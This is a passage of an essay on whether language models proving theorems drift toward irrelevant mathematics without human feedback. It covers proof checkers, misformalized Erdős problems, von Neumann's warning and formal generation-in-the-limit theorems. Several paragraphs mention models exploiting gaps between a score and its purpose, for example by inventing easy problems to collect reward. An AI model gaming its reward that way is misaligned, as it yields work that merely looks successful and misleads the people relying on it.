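# Can large language models keep to relevant mathematics without real-world feedback?

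## Relevance, correctness and the kinds of feedback

Large language models are programs that produce text, and since 2025 some of that text has been new mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes mathematicians who find and prove new results with systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes doing in a day what would once have taken weeks or months. But a proof can be correct and still concern something that no mathematician or user of mathematics has reason to care about. One claim is that a model working without outside correction will increasingly produce peripheral or useless mathematics of this kind.

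The claim is about how a system chooses its problems and whether it keeps to them, which is separate from whether it can prove theorems. By 2026, models plainly could prove theorems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists many results, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, which nine mathematicians verified. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, also separates the two issues. He asks readers to assume that AI tools will soon handle a reasonable share of research-level tasks, and then asks what mathematicians wanted from research in the first place.

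### Models, conjectures and proof checkers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first adjust them until the model predicts human writing well, including mathematical papers and textbooks. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each of a set of problems with checkable answers. A program marks the attempts right or wrong, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. This procedure does not require the problems to be interesting.

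A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved. Conjectures can turn out to be false, sometimes long after they were proposed. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flood and Harvest* that Euler's sum-of-powers conjecture stood for two centuries. It implied that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power, but 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

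An open problem is a question whose answer nobody knows, even if people have guessed at it. The best-known collection comes from Paul Erdős, who wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed problems throughout his life. Thomas Bloom's online index listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open on 31 October 2025, according to Sawhney and Sellke's chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). A problem labelled open may already have been solved. Sawhney had thought about Problem 490 as a graduate student and mentioned it to others as a beautiful problem, but he eventually found the solution in an old paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

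A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. The most important one here is Lean, in which people or models write proofs as code. The part of Lean that does the checking is deliberately small so that people can audit it, and Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumption can be wrong only if the checker is wrong, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

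Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, however, not whether that statement matches the intended problem. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, reports an audit of a collection of open problems formalized in Lean. Erdős Problem 507 concerns the smallest area of a triangle with its corners at three distinct points. The Lean version used signed areas, which can be negative, and allowed a corner to repeat, which gives a triangle with zero area. A valid proof of that version would not solve Erdős's problem.

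### A correct theorem that amounts to 1 + 1 = 2

Suppose that the formal statement is accurate and the proof is valid. The theorem may still be worthless. Li and colleagues wrote a short script that generated the following equation, which a machine then verified:

Γ(½)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)

The line simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2, though it looks like a discovery because it links Euler's identity, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function. The Gamma function at ½ is √π, so the first term is π/π, which is 1. Euler's identity gives e^(iπ) = −1, so the first bracket is 1. The golden ratio φ satisfies φ² = φ + 1, so the second bracket is also 1. The zeta function at 0 is −½, so the last bracket is 1. On the right, the alternating series adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, and the exponential of that is 2.

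Li and colleagues call such an output a triviality, meaning that it is valid but not worth stating. They distinguish trivialities from hallucinations, which are invalid, and from valuable statements, which are both valid and worth stating. They then prove theorems about how far a perfect checker can help a system produce valuable statements.

A question or result is relevant if it gives mathematicians, or people who use mathematics, a reason to care about it. Relevance is less clear-cut than correctness. The same paper calls 2592 = 2⁵ · 9² "charming, checkable, and still worthless", and a collector of number puzzles might well disagree with "worthless". Relevance also comes in degrees. Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, told Quanta Magazine that the open problem he had attacked with ChatGPT was not the most important one, "but I know 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution".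 Most published mathematics probably meets no higher standard than this modest and quite concrete one.

Whether a formal statement means what people took it to mean is a separate question from whether its proof is correct or whether it is relevant. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, a consultant's preprint, Kallel (2026) divides verification into validity, fidelity to the informal question and significance, and notes that a proof checker handles only validity. He argues that when checking takes almost no effort, the burden moves to the other two layers, where the number of qualified readers limits how fast work can proceed. The faulty Lean version of Problem 507 fails on fidelity, whereas the ornamented 1 + 1 = 2 is faithful but fails on significance.

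### Four kinds of external feedback

External feedback is any signal that does not come from the model's own text. It can come from a proof checker, a computation, a mathematician's judgement or success in use, and these sources correct different faults.

A proof checker helps a model correct faulty reasoning. When Lean rejects a step, the model can try another, thousands of times if necessary, with no person present. If people have written the target statement and locked it, the checker will also reject a proof of anything else. Locking the statement matters because some formal problems leave a blank for the answer, and *h1* notes that a free choice of answer can make an equation hold for no reason. For example, a system asked for the value of some quantity X can answer with X itself, and the checker will accept X = X.

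Computation can refute a conjecture, as it did with the sum of fifth powers, and it can score a construction. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that relies on scoring, a language model writes programs that build mathematical objects, and an evolutionary procedure develops the programs to find better objects. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. Such systems work best when the objective is a computable number, as Liu observes, and somebody has to decide which number is worth computing.

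Five mathematicians later used AlphaEvolve to look for permutations with a large "d-invariant", a measure of complexity that turns up in several parts of mathematics. The system ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of permuted items was a power of two. When the group studied those cases, they found enormous hypercubes that nobody had asked for or expected. The score rewarded large d-invariants but did not measure whether a hypercube was interesting, so the mathematicians had to judge that themselves.

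A person can also exercise this kind of judgement while the model is still working. Ryu used ChatGPT on a problem from 1983, which was whether a method of Yurii Nesterov's for finding the minimum of a function always converges to that minimum. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs, but each contained correct and possibly useful partial results. He checked every answer, kept the correct parts and fed them into the next prompt. After about 12 hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later the full result. Ryu described his role as "the verifier". In principle Lean could have done some of that work, but it could not have picked the problem or decided which correct parts deserved another prompt.

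Success in use is the slowest kind of feedback. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) lists providing tools for applications as one of the four main functions of mathematics, alongside discovering truths, contributing to culture and training minds. An engineer who applies a theorem finds out whether it meets a need, which can't be learned by inspecting the proof. But much of pure mathematics has no application yet, so a system that relied on this feedback could wait decades for it. Tao remarks that many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have fully digested the underlying theory.

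Only mathematicians' judgement and success in use count as real-world feedback in the strict sense. A model connected to Lean and to a computer, with no people involved, gets plenty of external feedback but no real-world feedback. The two are easy to confuse because mathematics offers so much exact checking. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that exact tests exist only where someone has fixed the rules beforehand, as in games, formal mathematics or programs that come with tests. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) similarly says that a computer can easily run a program or check a formal theorem, but that judging novelty and explanatory significance takes expert readers.

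### Feedback in training and feedback during a run

The same signal has different effects depending on when the model receives it. During training, it changes the model's parameters, which affects everything the model does afterwards. During a run, the parameters ordinarily stay fixed, so feedback can change only the context, which is the text the model has in front of it as it writes. The software around the model, which researchers call a harness, manages the context. It runs searches and programs for the model, adds the results and compresses older material when space runs short.

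A model that runs alone still draws on human mathematics, because it learned from papers and textbooks that people chose to write, publish and teach from. Tao describes a slow process in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find the right proof for it and absorb it into the standard toolkit, and he notes that AI tools are trained on the output of that process. A model therefore retains a record of what earlier mathematicians found worth keeping. It is uncertain how well this record can guide work on new problems. Tao calls generative AI "ungrounded" because it optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output and is unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is meant to measure.

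Training can also continue without people. A system can propose a proof, have a checker test it, and use the result as the next training signal. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes this as a loop that once included people and now runs without them. This case is more serious than a long run with fixed parameters because the parameters can change, and the only signal guiding those changes is whether the proofs are valid. Evidence from one case does not necessarily apply to the other.

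Human judgement also enters through the prompt. Someone who types in an Erdős problem has already chosen a target that at least one mathematician cared about. If the model then solves it after a day of work without help, the solution is good evidence that the model can prove things, and perhaps that it can stay with a task, but very little evidence that it can tell which problems are worth working on.

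### What drift can mean

Drift means that the share of irrelevant questions, ideas or results grows as a system keeps working without outside correction. Quite different processes could cause it.

A system may wander off its topic. Liu, who builds such systems, reports that even the strongest models in general-purpose harnesses lose track of which line of work they are pursuing when one context holds several. Wandering sometimes leads somewhere worthwhile, as with the hypercubes, which answered a question nobody had asked. In that case, though, five specialists were reading the output the next morning.

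Problem substitution is harder to spot, because the system seems to stay on its task while answering an easier question or a different reading of the one people meant. One missing condition made this possible in Erdős Problem 728. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than some fixed fraction of n, and with a + b exceeding n by more than a constant times log n. As written, it set no upper limit on that excess, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) records that the omission made the literal statement trivial. If a = b = n, both products equal n!·n!, so the divisibility is automatic, and the excess is n, which for large n is far more than the problem requires. The repaired version rules this answer out by requiring the excess to stay within a constant multiple of log n.

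*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the first AI-generated solution, obtained by a user named Barreto, settled one version of the problem while it was still unclear what Erdős had intended. Contributors to the problem's web forum then worked out which version should count as the problem. On 5 January 2026, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, whether its argument could be upgraded to cover that version, and it could. The model did the mathematics, but the correction about which version to solve came from people on the forum.

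A system may also accumulate trivial results by staying on topic and answering exactly the questions it has set itself, when none of them was worth asking. A proof checker does not prevent this, since every item passes. Li and colleagues mention that people who build theorem-proving systems ask whether it is a fault if a pipeline certifies 100,000 statements a day and almost all of them are shallow. The number alone does not answer that question. A pipeline whose output is 99 per cent trivial on the first day and 99 per cent trivial a year later is wasteful, but it has not drifted. To show drift, an experiment has to compare early and late output from the same system, and someone has to judge the relevance of both.

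## The argument that mathematics drifts without feedback, and the replies

Mathematicians worried about drift in their subject long before computers could write proofs. The best-known statement of this worry is in *The Mathematician* (von Neumann, 1947), an essay on how mathematics relates to the natural sciences. Von Neumann, who worked in both pure and applied mathematics, thought a field could go wrong without anyone proving anything false.

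### Von Neumann's stream

In the essay, von Neumann defends two claims that are in tension. The first is that mathematical ideas originate in experience, and that some of the best inspirations of modern mathematics, and he believed the very best, came from the natural sciences. The second is that once a mathematical subject exists, mathematicians develop it for almost entirely aesthetic reasons. They like a problem that is easy to state and hard to approach, then a surprising twist that makes it easy. If the deduction is long, they want a simple principle that explains the detours.

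Von Neumann compares this with theoretical physics, where problems mostly come from outside. When an experiment contradicts a theory, somebody has to resolve the contradiction, so most theorists of his day worked in one or two narrow fields. A mathematician who gets stuck on an important problem can turn to something else.

He argues that this freedom becomes dangerous when a subject has moved far from its empirical source. The subject may then develop "along the line of least resistance", which presumably means taking up whatever question the existing methods can answer next, and separate into "a multitude of insignificant branches". The only remedy he offers is to bring in fresh ideas from experience.

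He allows that distance does no harm if neighbouring subjects keep closer empirical ties, or if people "with an exceptionally well-developed taste" influence the field. Taste here means the ability to tell in advance which questions, definitions and results will prove worthwhile. Much of the present dispute is about whether a language model can have it.

The essay offers little evidence for the danger. Von Neumann says that tracing particular fields as they turned "baroque" would be easy but too technical, and he names none. He also warns his audience that these are one man's unsystematic impressions. The claim is therefore the judgement of a very experienced mathematician rather than a historical finding.

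### Poincaré on invention as selection

Several decades earlier, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had argued in *L'Invention Mathématique* that anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but that the possible combinations are infinite and most have no interest. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote. He thought the facts worth studying were those that reveal a kinship between other facts, long known but wrongly thought unrelated. Combinations of ideas from distant fields are usually sterile, he added, but a very few of them are the most fruitful of all.

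The sterile ones among these combinations hardly ever occur to a good mathematician, who therefore doesn't have to inspect them all and throw most away. Poincaré guessed that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations, and that a feeling for mathematical beauty admits only the harmonious ones to consciousness. This feeling does not guarantee truth. He noticed that when one of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, it would nearly always have been elegant if true. A model connected to a proof checker has a far better test of truth than Poincaré had, but the checker does not select which combinations are worth considering.

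Poincaré doubted that a machine could apply such a sieve, because the rules are "felt rather than formulated". He was thinking of machines that follow fixed, explicit rules. A language model learns from examples which continuations to prefer, without anyone writing down the rules, so his doubt does not apply directly. Whether the examples teach the right preferences is still an open question.

### The argument applied to language models

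The modern argument adds some facts about training to these older ideas. Written out, it has four premises:

1. True statements vastly outnumber worthwhile ones.
2. A proof checker accepts both alike.
3. Training rewards what a program can check.
4. A model's output becomes its next input, so small departures from relevant problems can accumulate.

The conclusion is that a growing share of a model's mathematics will be irrelevant unless something outside the model corrects it.

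The claims about numbers and proof checkers are established. The claim about rewards is true of one stage of training but misleading about another. The last premise combines a fact, that output becomes input, with a conjecture, that departures accumulate.

Even if true, the first two premises explain only why a system might produce a lot of irrelevant mathematics, not why the share of it would grow. To explain growth, the argument must also assume either that the effect accumulates during a run or that training continues without people, with the reward for checkable work still changing the parameters.

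### True statements outnumber worthwhile ones

Irrelevant theorems do far outnumber relevant ones, since anyone can turn one theorem into endlessly many by adding zero to one side, attaching a condition that has no effect, or joining it to an unrelated theorem with "and". But a language model does not draw at random from all true statements, so we can infer little from this imbalance about what a particular system will produce. Human mathematicians have the same endless supply of irrelevant theorems, and by Poincaré's account they barely notice them. The imbalance supports the argument for drift only if there is also some reason to think that the system chooses badly.

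There may also be more worthwhile work than a list of famous theorems suggests. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), an overview of the field, mentions reorganizing proofs, weakening the conditions of known theorems and finding obscure existing solutions as valuable tasks that people neglect. These tasks are close to what von Neumann meant by the line of least resistance, but some of them are useful.

The same overview argues that an AI can reasonably propose many ideas that are unlikely to be correct, as long as checking them takes little effort compared with the value of a success. This argument works well for wrong proofs, because Lean can reject them, but poorly for irrelevant theorems, because a person has to read them.

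### A proof checker accepts both alike

This follows from what a proof checker does. Li and colleagues put it as "validity is not value". *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) further argues that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, which is roughly what the proof adds to knowledge and understanding. Ryu's use of ChatGPT's wrong proofs gives some idea of how a faulty proof can be valuable. *AI for Mathematics*, however, calls formal validity a necessary condition for mathematical value. This disagreement doesn't affect the drift argument, which relies only on their shared view that correctness is not sufficient.

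*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* concludes that a machine which reliably generated correct proofs might not advance mathematics much. It describes proof assistants, which work alongside mathematicians, as more promising.

But there may be other tests within mathematics. In 2022 Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics at Columbia University, asked in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* how mathematics stays healthy. Peter Shor, best known for a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers, replied that he found it remarkable when an established theorem in one discipline turned out to be exactly the tool another discipline needed. His gut feeling was that this happens because the people in the first discipline had good taste. He called such connections "almost the only sure sign" that a research direction was worthwhile,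 but added that some worthwhile directions never produce them.

Shor's test resembles Poincaré's idea of hidden kinship, and it needs no experiment. A program could apply a crude version by counting how often proofs in one area use theorems from another. The count would have to exclude needless uses, like those in the ornamented 1 + 1 = 2. In Shor's cases, the borrowed theorem makes progress possible where people were stuck.

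The main weakness of the test is that its result comes late. A theorem has to exist before anyone in another field can need it, and the need may arise decades later. The test is therefore a good way to judge a body of finished work, but it helps a model much less in deciding what to try next.

### Training rewards what a program can check

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers fits this description exactly. Developers rely on such problems partly because there is little else in research that a program can score. In *pAI/MSc*, a memo from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) compare theoretical research with the tasks on which AI agents have recently done well. An agent is a model that a harness lets act over many steps. Their example is AutoResearch, in which an agent tries to improve the training of a model by editing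 a single file. Each trial lasts at most five minutes, and a program scores the result by how well the trained model predicts text it was not trained on.

Theory has none of these advantages. The range of possible ideas is unbounded, a result's significance may become clear only years later, and no quick numerical score captures novelty, correctness and lasting value together. Abdelmoneum and colleagues add that people can easily game a measure of research quality once they treat it as a target. A program can often check individual steps of a theoretical paper but cannot yet reliably score its overall value.

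The memo is about agents at work and does not discuss how training shapes a model's taste. But the missing score is also an obstacle in training, because a developer can't automatically reward a quality that no program can measure.

Training does not necessarily make a model's taste worse. When people supply the problems, the reward improves the model's ability to solve them and may leave its judgment of which problems to pose roughly unchanged. The risk is greater if the system also invents the problems. It receives a reward for solving an easy problem and nothing for failing to solve a deep one, so the easiest way to get more reward may be to produce many easy problems. That would be an almost literal case of von Neumann's line of least resistance. Whether it happens depends on how developers design the reward.

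The most important reply is that a model learns from human mathematics before reinforcement learning starts, and may pick up some taste there. Eric Lehman, another commenter under Woit's post, argued that a powerful enough model, pushed hard enough to imitate human language, has to reproduce some of the thinking behind it. He expected the same of mathematical writing. If he is right, a model can learn the rules of taste from examples, so our inability to formulate them matters less than Poincaré thought.

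Lehman also suggested, tentatively, that machines might end up with better taste than people. Knowing what mathematics was useful in the past is one way to anticipate what will be useful, and a large model reads more than a person could in a lifetime.

This reply is plausible, and it undermines any version of the argument that assumes a model begins with no sense of relevance. But papers mostly record the questions that worked out, and much less often the dull ones that somebody considered briefly and dropped. Mathematicians exercise a lot of their taste in deciding what to drop, so a model could learn from papers what worthwhile mathematics looks like without learning how to find more of it.

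A model could also lose the taste it inherits from human text. Will Sawin, a mathematician who commented on the same post, expected systems that construct formal proofs to eventually train mostly on synthetic, program-generated data, because people have written too few formal proofs. He thought the taste of such systems might depend heavily on how people construct that data. The reply that models inherit taste from human text is therefore strongest for a model that has just trained on mathematicians' writing, and weaker for one that has since trained for a long time on machine-made problems.

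### A model's output becomes its next input

A system's output does become its input, both within a run and when the system trains on its own proofs. But we can't infer from this whether small departures from relevant mathematics add up.

The disagreement is about whether a system that strays from a relevant problem returns to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the problem at each step. If it never returns, the chance that it is still on the problem is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, after 100 steps and about 5 per cent after 300. If instead it has a 9 per cent chance of returning at each step once it has strayed, the share of time it spends off the problem rises and levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10 per cent.

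A model is equally likely to stray from relevant mathematics with or without human correction, but correction makes it more likely to return. The dispute is over how likely it is to return without correction. The drift argument assumes that the chance is close to zero, while the replies about taste hold that the model can supply some of the correction itself from what it has learned.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues built a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on the theory of machine learning. They report that earlier versions often kept working long after the main parts of a paper were good enough, which wasted computation and occasionally made the paper worse through excessive editing or a gradual change of scope. The system now stops at set points and asks a person for direction when more work seems likely to add little.

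They also found that a single agent planning a project tended to settle too quickly on something generic that only looked attractive. Plans improved when several agents with different goals debated them. One agent pressed for questions that practitioners care about, one for rigorous and possibly new mathematics, and one for a strong narrative. This somewhat supports the replies, since the plans improved through models criticising each other. But people had decided that one of the agents should argue for practical relevance.

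All of this is the developers' own account, without measurements, and it concerns papers that mix theory with experiments. It makes the conjecture about accumulation reasonable enough to test, but controlled experiments on long runs are better evidence of how often it is true.

### Theoretical physics without new experiments

People who expect drift often point to human fields that lost contact with experiment. Woit's example is string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and makes its distinctive predictions mostly at energies no experiment can reach. He writes that von Neumann's warning describes what happened to string theory "all too well".

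In a later post, *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit considers what AI will add. The physicist Steve Hsu had announced that *Physics Letters B* had published his article based on original work by GPT-5. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, examined the article, judged its ideas incorrect, and predicted a wave of papers that pass peer review because they look technically sound. Woit thought even this prediction was too optimistic because, in his view, the field has strong pressures to produce worthless work and no mechanism for recognizing it.

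Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who is also critical of the field, replied that Woit's word "nonsense" was somewhat harsh for the article. She agreed that a flood was likely but partly welcomed it. She argued that if software can invent a new particle theory and do all its routine mathematics, journals may finally refuse to publish such theories, as she thinks they should have done 20 years ago. Woit did not see why a flood would help reviewers learn to tell good work from bad.

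If Woit's account is accurate, it weakens von Neumann's second exception. String theory attracted many talented people who read and criticised each other's work, and their taste did not keep the field from drifting. But the account is contested. In an online discussion of a different field, one commenter defended string theory as a leading candidate because it can accommodate everything physicists observe, and another replied that a great many versions can do that and no experiment can distinguish between them. The GPT-5 article is also a weaker example than it seems, because Oppenheim's complaint was that it was wrong, and a careful enough reader can catch an error without judging the paper's relevance.

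### Agent foundations

Those commenters argued about string theory in a discussion of agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents. Researchers in this field hope to learn what a very capable goal-directed AI would do and how to make one safe. In *Agent foundations* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Alex Altair explains why he runs no experiments. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, building them would be dangerous, and he thinks current AI models do not show the phenomenon he is studying.

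Altair compares his work to the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what computing machines can and cannot do, and Altair doubts that experiments resolved any of the difficulties along the way. He believes people already have enough experience of agents to find the right theory by thinking.

The longest comment under the post disputes this reasoning. People hear about pure mathematics that later proves useful because it makes a good story, but they don't hear about the far larger amount that never finds a use. Computation may be a rare example of an intuitive idea with a neat mathematical form. A researcher who cannot think of a relevant experiment also cannot discover that a theory is the wrong one for the question, however rigorous its theorems are. The commenter wanted theories of agency to start by making predictions about people and existing AI models, which are available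 for study.

Another commenter answered that thinking without experiments has produced information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's ideas about simultaneity, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that such ideas lasted because scientists later tested and refined them. Altair said the critic had exaggerated his position. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched reality, and he intended to apply a theory once he had one that made strong claims. After more than three years he did not have one, and he would not have been surprised to need a few more years.

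Altair had described Turing as trying to understand computation in order to build better computers. A reader of Andrew Hodges's biography pointed out in the thread that Turing had been trying to solve a purely mathematical problem posed by David Hilbert. One of the most useful theories of the century therefore came from a question internal to mathematics, which supports the replies. But Hilbert had about as much taste as anyone, and von Neumann made an exception for mathematics guided by people with such taste.

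Little of this debate is about AI doing the research. One exception is *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question a LessWrong user asked in March 2026. A researcher answered that he and a colleague tried models about once a day. He said the models were good at finding known facts and occasionally combined a few of them into a dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding words that did not make sense together. Asked later about two newer models, Fable and Sol, he said it was too early to tell.

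His complaint is about incoherent theory, which is a different fault from valid but irrelevant theory. But it does show why drift could be hard to detect in a field like this. Without a proof checker or an experiment, only an expert can tell a new idea from a string of plausible terms.

### Pure mathematics as a counterexample

Pure mathematics has had little contact with experiment for a long time, and few people think that it has become worthless. Von Neumann himself notes that mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory as abstract subjects with no application in view, and that both became very useful in physics, one after a decade and the other after a century. He also mentions abstract algebra, topology and set theory as important fields whose empirical origins are remote or untraceable.

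The critic of agent foundations would say that people remember differential geometry and group theory because they found applications, and forget the pure mathematics that didn't. The objection is fair if "fruitful" means useful outside mathematics. It is weaker if a result is relevant whenever mathematicians have reason to care about it, since most pure mathematics that never found an application still interested somebody.

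A commenter on Woit's first post suggests that mathematics stays healthy because mathematicians need one another. On this view, physicists all want the equation for a single universe, and each defends a favourite candidate. Mathematicians study many abstract worlds and would isolate themselves if each defended only one, so they look for connections between those worlds instead. This would explain both Shor's links and von Neumann's exception for fields with healthy neighbours.

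Pure mathematicians do without experiments, but they get a great deal of feedback from other mathematicians, who referee their papers, ignore their dull theorems and tell them when a problem is not worth a year's work. The history of the subject is good evidence that mathematics can thrive without feedback from nature, but it includes hardly any examples of mathematics that thrived for generations without feedback from people. It is therefore limited evidence about what a model could do working alone.

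### What each side predicts

One commenter under Woit's first post, who was then working at OpenAI, joked in 2022 that once machines could solve problems like an olympiad gold medallist, people would fall back on saying that the machines lacked the taste of "John von Neumann and his friends". The joke is a useful warning that unless critics say what would count against a complaint about taste, they can keep making it however many proofs machines produce.

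If the drift argument is right, the share of irrelevant work from one system should rise over a long run, or over successive rounds of training on its own problems, and occasional human direction should bring it down again. Better provers should also produce more trivia when left alone, because they can prove more of whatever they propose. Shor asked whether theorems would keep turning out to be the tools that other fields need if computers chose the directions of research. The drift argument implies that this would happen much less often.

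If the replies are right, a system may produce plenty of trivia from the start, but the share should level off because the system returns to relevant problems without help. For models trained on more text, judgments about which statements matter should match mathematicians' more closely, even for statements too new to have a reputation. Some results that a model selects on its own should later prove useful to people working on other problems.

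Sawin's comment leaves open the possibility that a model's judgement deteriorates after long training on synthetic problems. That result would support the argument about training, but it would not show what happens when a model with fixed parameters works alone for a week.

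## What theorems say about proof checking and mathematical value

The first two premises of the drift argument are that worthwhile statements are scarce and that proof checkers do not test whether a statement is worthwhile. Both are precise enough to model mathematically. Li and colleagues did so in *Flood and Harvest*, a preprint dated June 2026, by extending an earlier model that has no checker and covers text of any kind.

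### Language generation in the limit

In this area of theory, a language is an infinite set of strings, which could be English sentences, whole numbers, or theorems written out with their proofs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a generator. Both have the same, possibly infinite, list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must output one it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether its output belongs to the target. The generator succeeds if, from some round on, all its outputs belong to the target.

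Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds on every such list. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can, in general, work out which language is the target, even for quite simple families of languages.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) explains why the natural first attempt, settling on the first candidate that contains every string seen so far, can go wrong permanently. If that candidate contains the whole target and other strings too, no example will ever conflict with it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), by the same three researchers, outlines the successful algorithm. It keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and takes its output from far down the chain. After enough examples, the target is somewhere in the chain and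 every candidate after it is a subset of the target, so the output belongs to the target.

The generator gains this safety but loses breadth. In an example from *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the target is all positive whole numbers. A generator that outputs only new powers of 10 succeeds at the game, though it misses nearly all of the target.

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measure how much of the target a generator produces. They put the target's strings in a fixed order, count how many of the first N the generator outputs before the adversary reveals them, and divide by N. The lower density is the lowest level to which this fraction keeps returning as N grows. No deterministic generator can guarantee a lower density above 1/2, since the adversary can always reveal the first unused string and so take about every other string. If the adversary reveals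 only part of the target, with density α, the best guarantee is α/2. Their paper *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that a generator can achieve both figures.

### Valid, valuable and recorded statements

In the model used by Li and colleagues, the formal language F contains every string that the proof checker accepts, and H, the set of valuable statements, lies inside F. The generator has no direct access to H. The adversary reveals only C, a part of H that stands for the mathematical literature and has density α in H. The other valuable statements may never appear. Before each output, the generator can use the checker to test any finite number of strings.

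An output is then one of three things:

- false, if it lies outside F;
- trivial, if it lies in F but not in H;
- valuable, if it lies in H and the adversary has not yet revealed it.

Coverage, written c, is the lower density in H of all the valuable statements that the generator ever outputs.

The model leaves value undefined. H can be any infinite subset of F that is on the list of candidates, so the theorems do not depend on a theory of what makes mathematics interesting. The model also leaves out most of the difficulty of proving things. Lean checks a proof that somebody has already found, whereas the generator in this model can search through F without having to find proofs, so the model covers only the choice among theorems.

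### What a perfect checker adds

Theorem 3.1 is about the most ambitious goal. The generator may now output a set of statements in each round, and from some round on, this set must be exactly the unseen part of H.

Some lists of candidates make this impossible. Suppose the statements are numbered, and either all of them are valuable or, for some j, only the odd-numbered ones and the first j even-numbered ones are. Any finite set of examples from the literature fits both "all of them" and one of the smaller sets. A generator that outputs everything will include infinitely many trivialities if a smaller set is correct. If it outputs only a smaller set and all the statements are valuable, it will miss infinitely many valuable ones.

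In 1980, Dana Angluin identified the condition that prevents this trap. Each candidate must have a finite "tell-tale", a set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, those smaller candidates are ruled out. By Theorem 3.1, for a fixed F, a generator can reach the goal exactly when the candidates for H meet Angluin's condition, with or without a checker.

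The proof uses the fact that the checker's answers depend only on F, so they are the same whichever candidate is the true H. A generator that already knows F could write down all the answers in advance. If F is unknown, the checker helps the generator find it but adds nothing after that. A system that works in Lean starts with the formal rules fixed, so the case of a known F applies.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that the goal becomes achievable for every countable list if the generator also receives examples from outside the target, which here means statements that are false or not worth stating. A checker can supply only the false ones. It can't label a true statement "not worth stating", which is roughly what a referee does by turning down a correct but dull paper. Li and colleagues remark that one such example would remove the obstacle entirely, but this is too strong, because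 an adversary could choose a statement that is trivial under every candidate and so rules none of them out. They also cite a result by Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang that a finite number of questions about the target adds nothing to what is possible in the limit, while an unlimited number does. Within the theory, then, human judgement can do what a checker can't, but people have to keep supplying it.

Theorem 3.2 shows that a checker helps when the generator only has to include every unseen valuable statement and avoid false ones, with trivialities allowed. A generator with a checker can always do this by outputting every unseen member of F, but without a checker there are lists on which no generator can. In Li and colleagues' example, statements that are valuable under one candidate are false under another, so a generator that includes them all risks asserting infinitely many falsehoods.

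They say that with a checker, the unavoidable errors are trivial statements rather than false ones. This is a real benefit, but the generator in the proof prints all of formal mathematics, so a reader would still have to find the valuable part.

### The price of avoiding trivialities

The central result concerns how much a generator can cover if it tries to avoid trivialities. It uses a small family of cases that Li and colleagues call the tight family. Let K′ be the even numbers, and let K be an evenly spread subset containing a share α of them. The odd numbers are always trivial. Either all of K′ is valuable or only K is, and in both cases the adversary reveals exactly the members of K, so the generator sees the same literature. That literature eventually includes every valuable statement if only K is valuable, but a share 1 − α of the valuable statements never appears in it if all of K′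 is valuable.

The best guaranteed coverage when K′ is the truth is

- c = α/2, if the generator must produce only finitely many trivialities in every case;
- c = 1 − α/2, if it may produce infinitely many, even as a vanishing share of its output.

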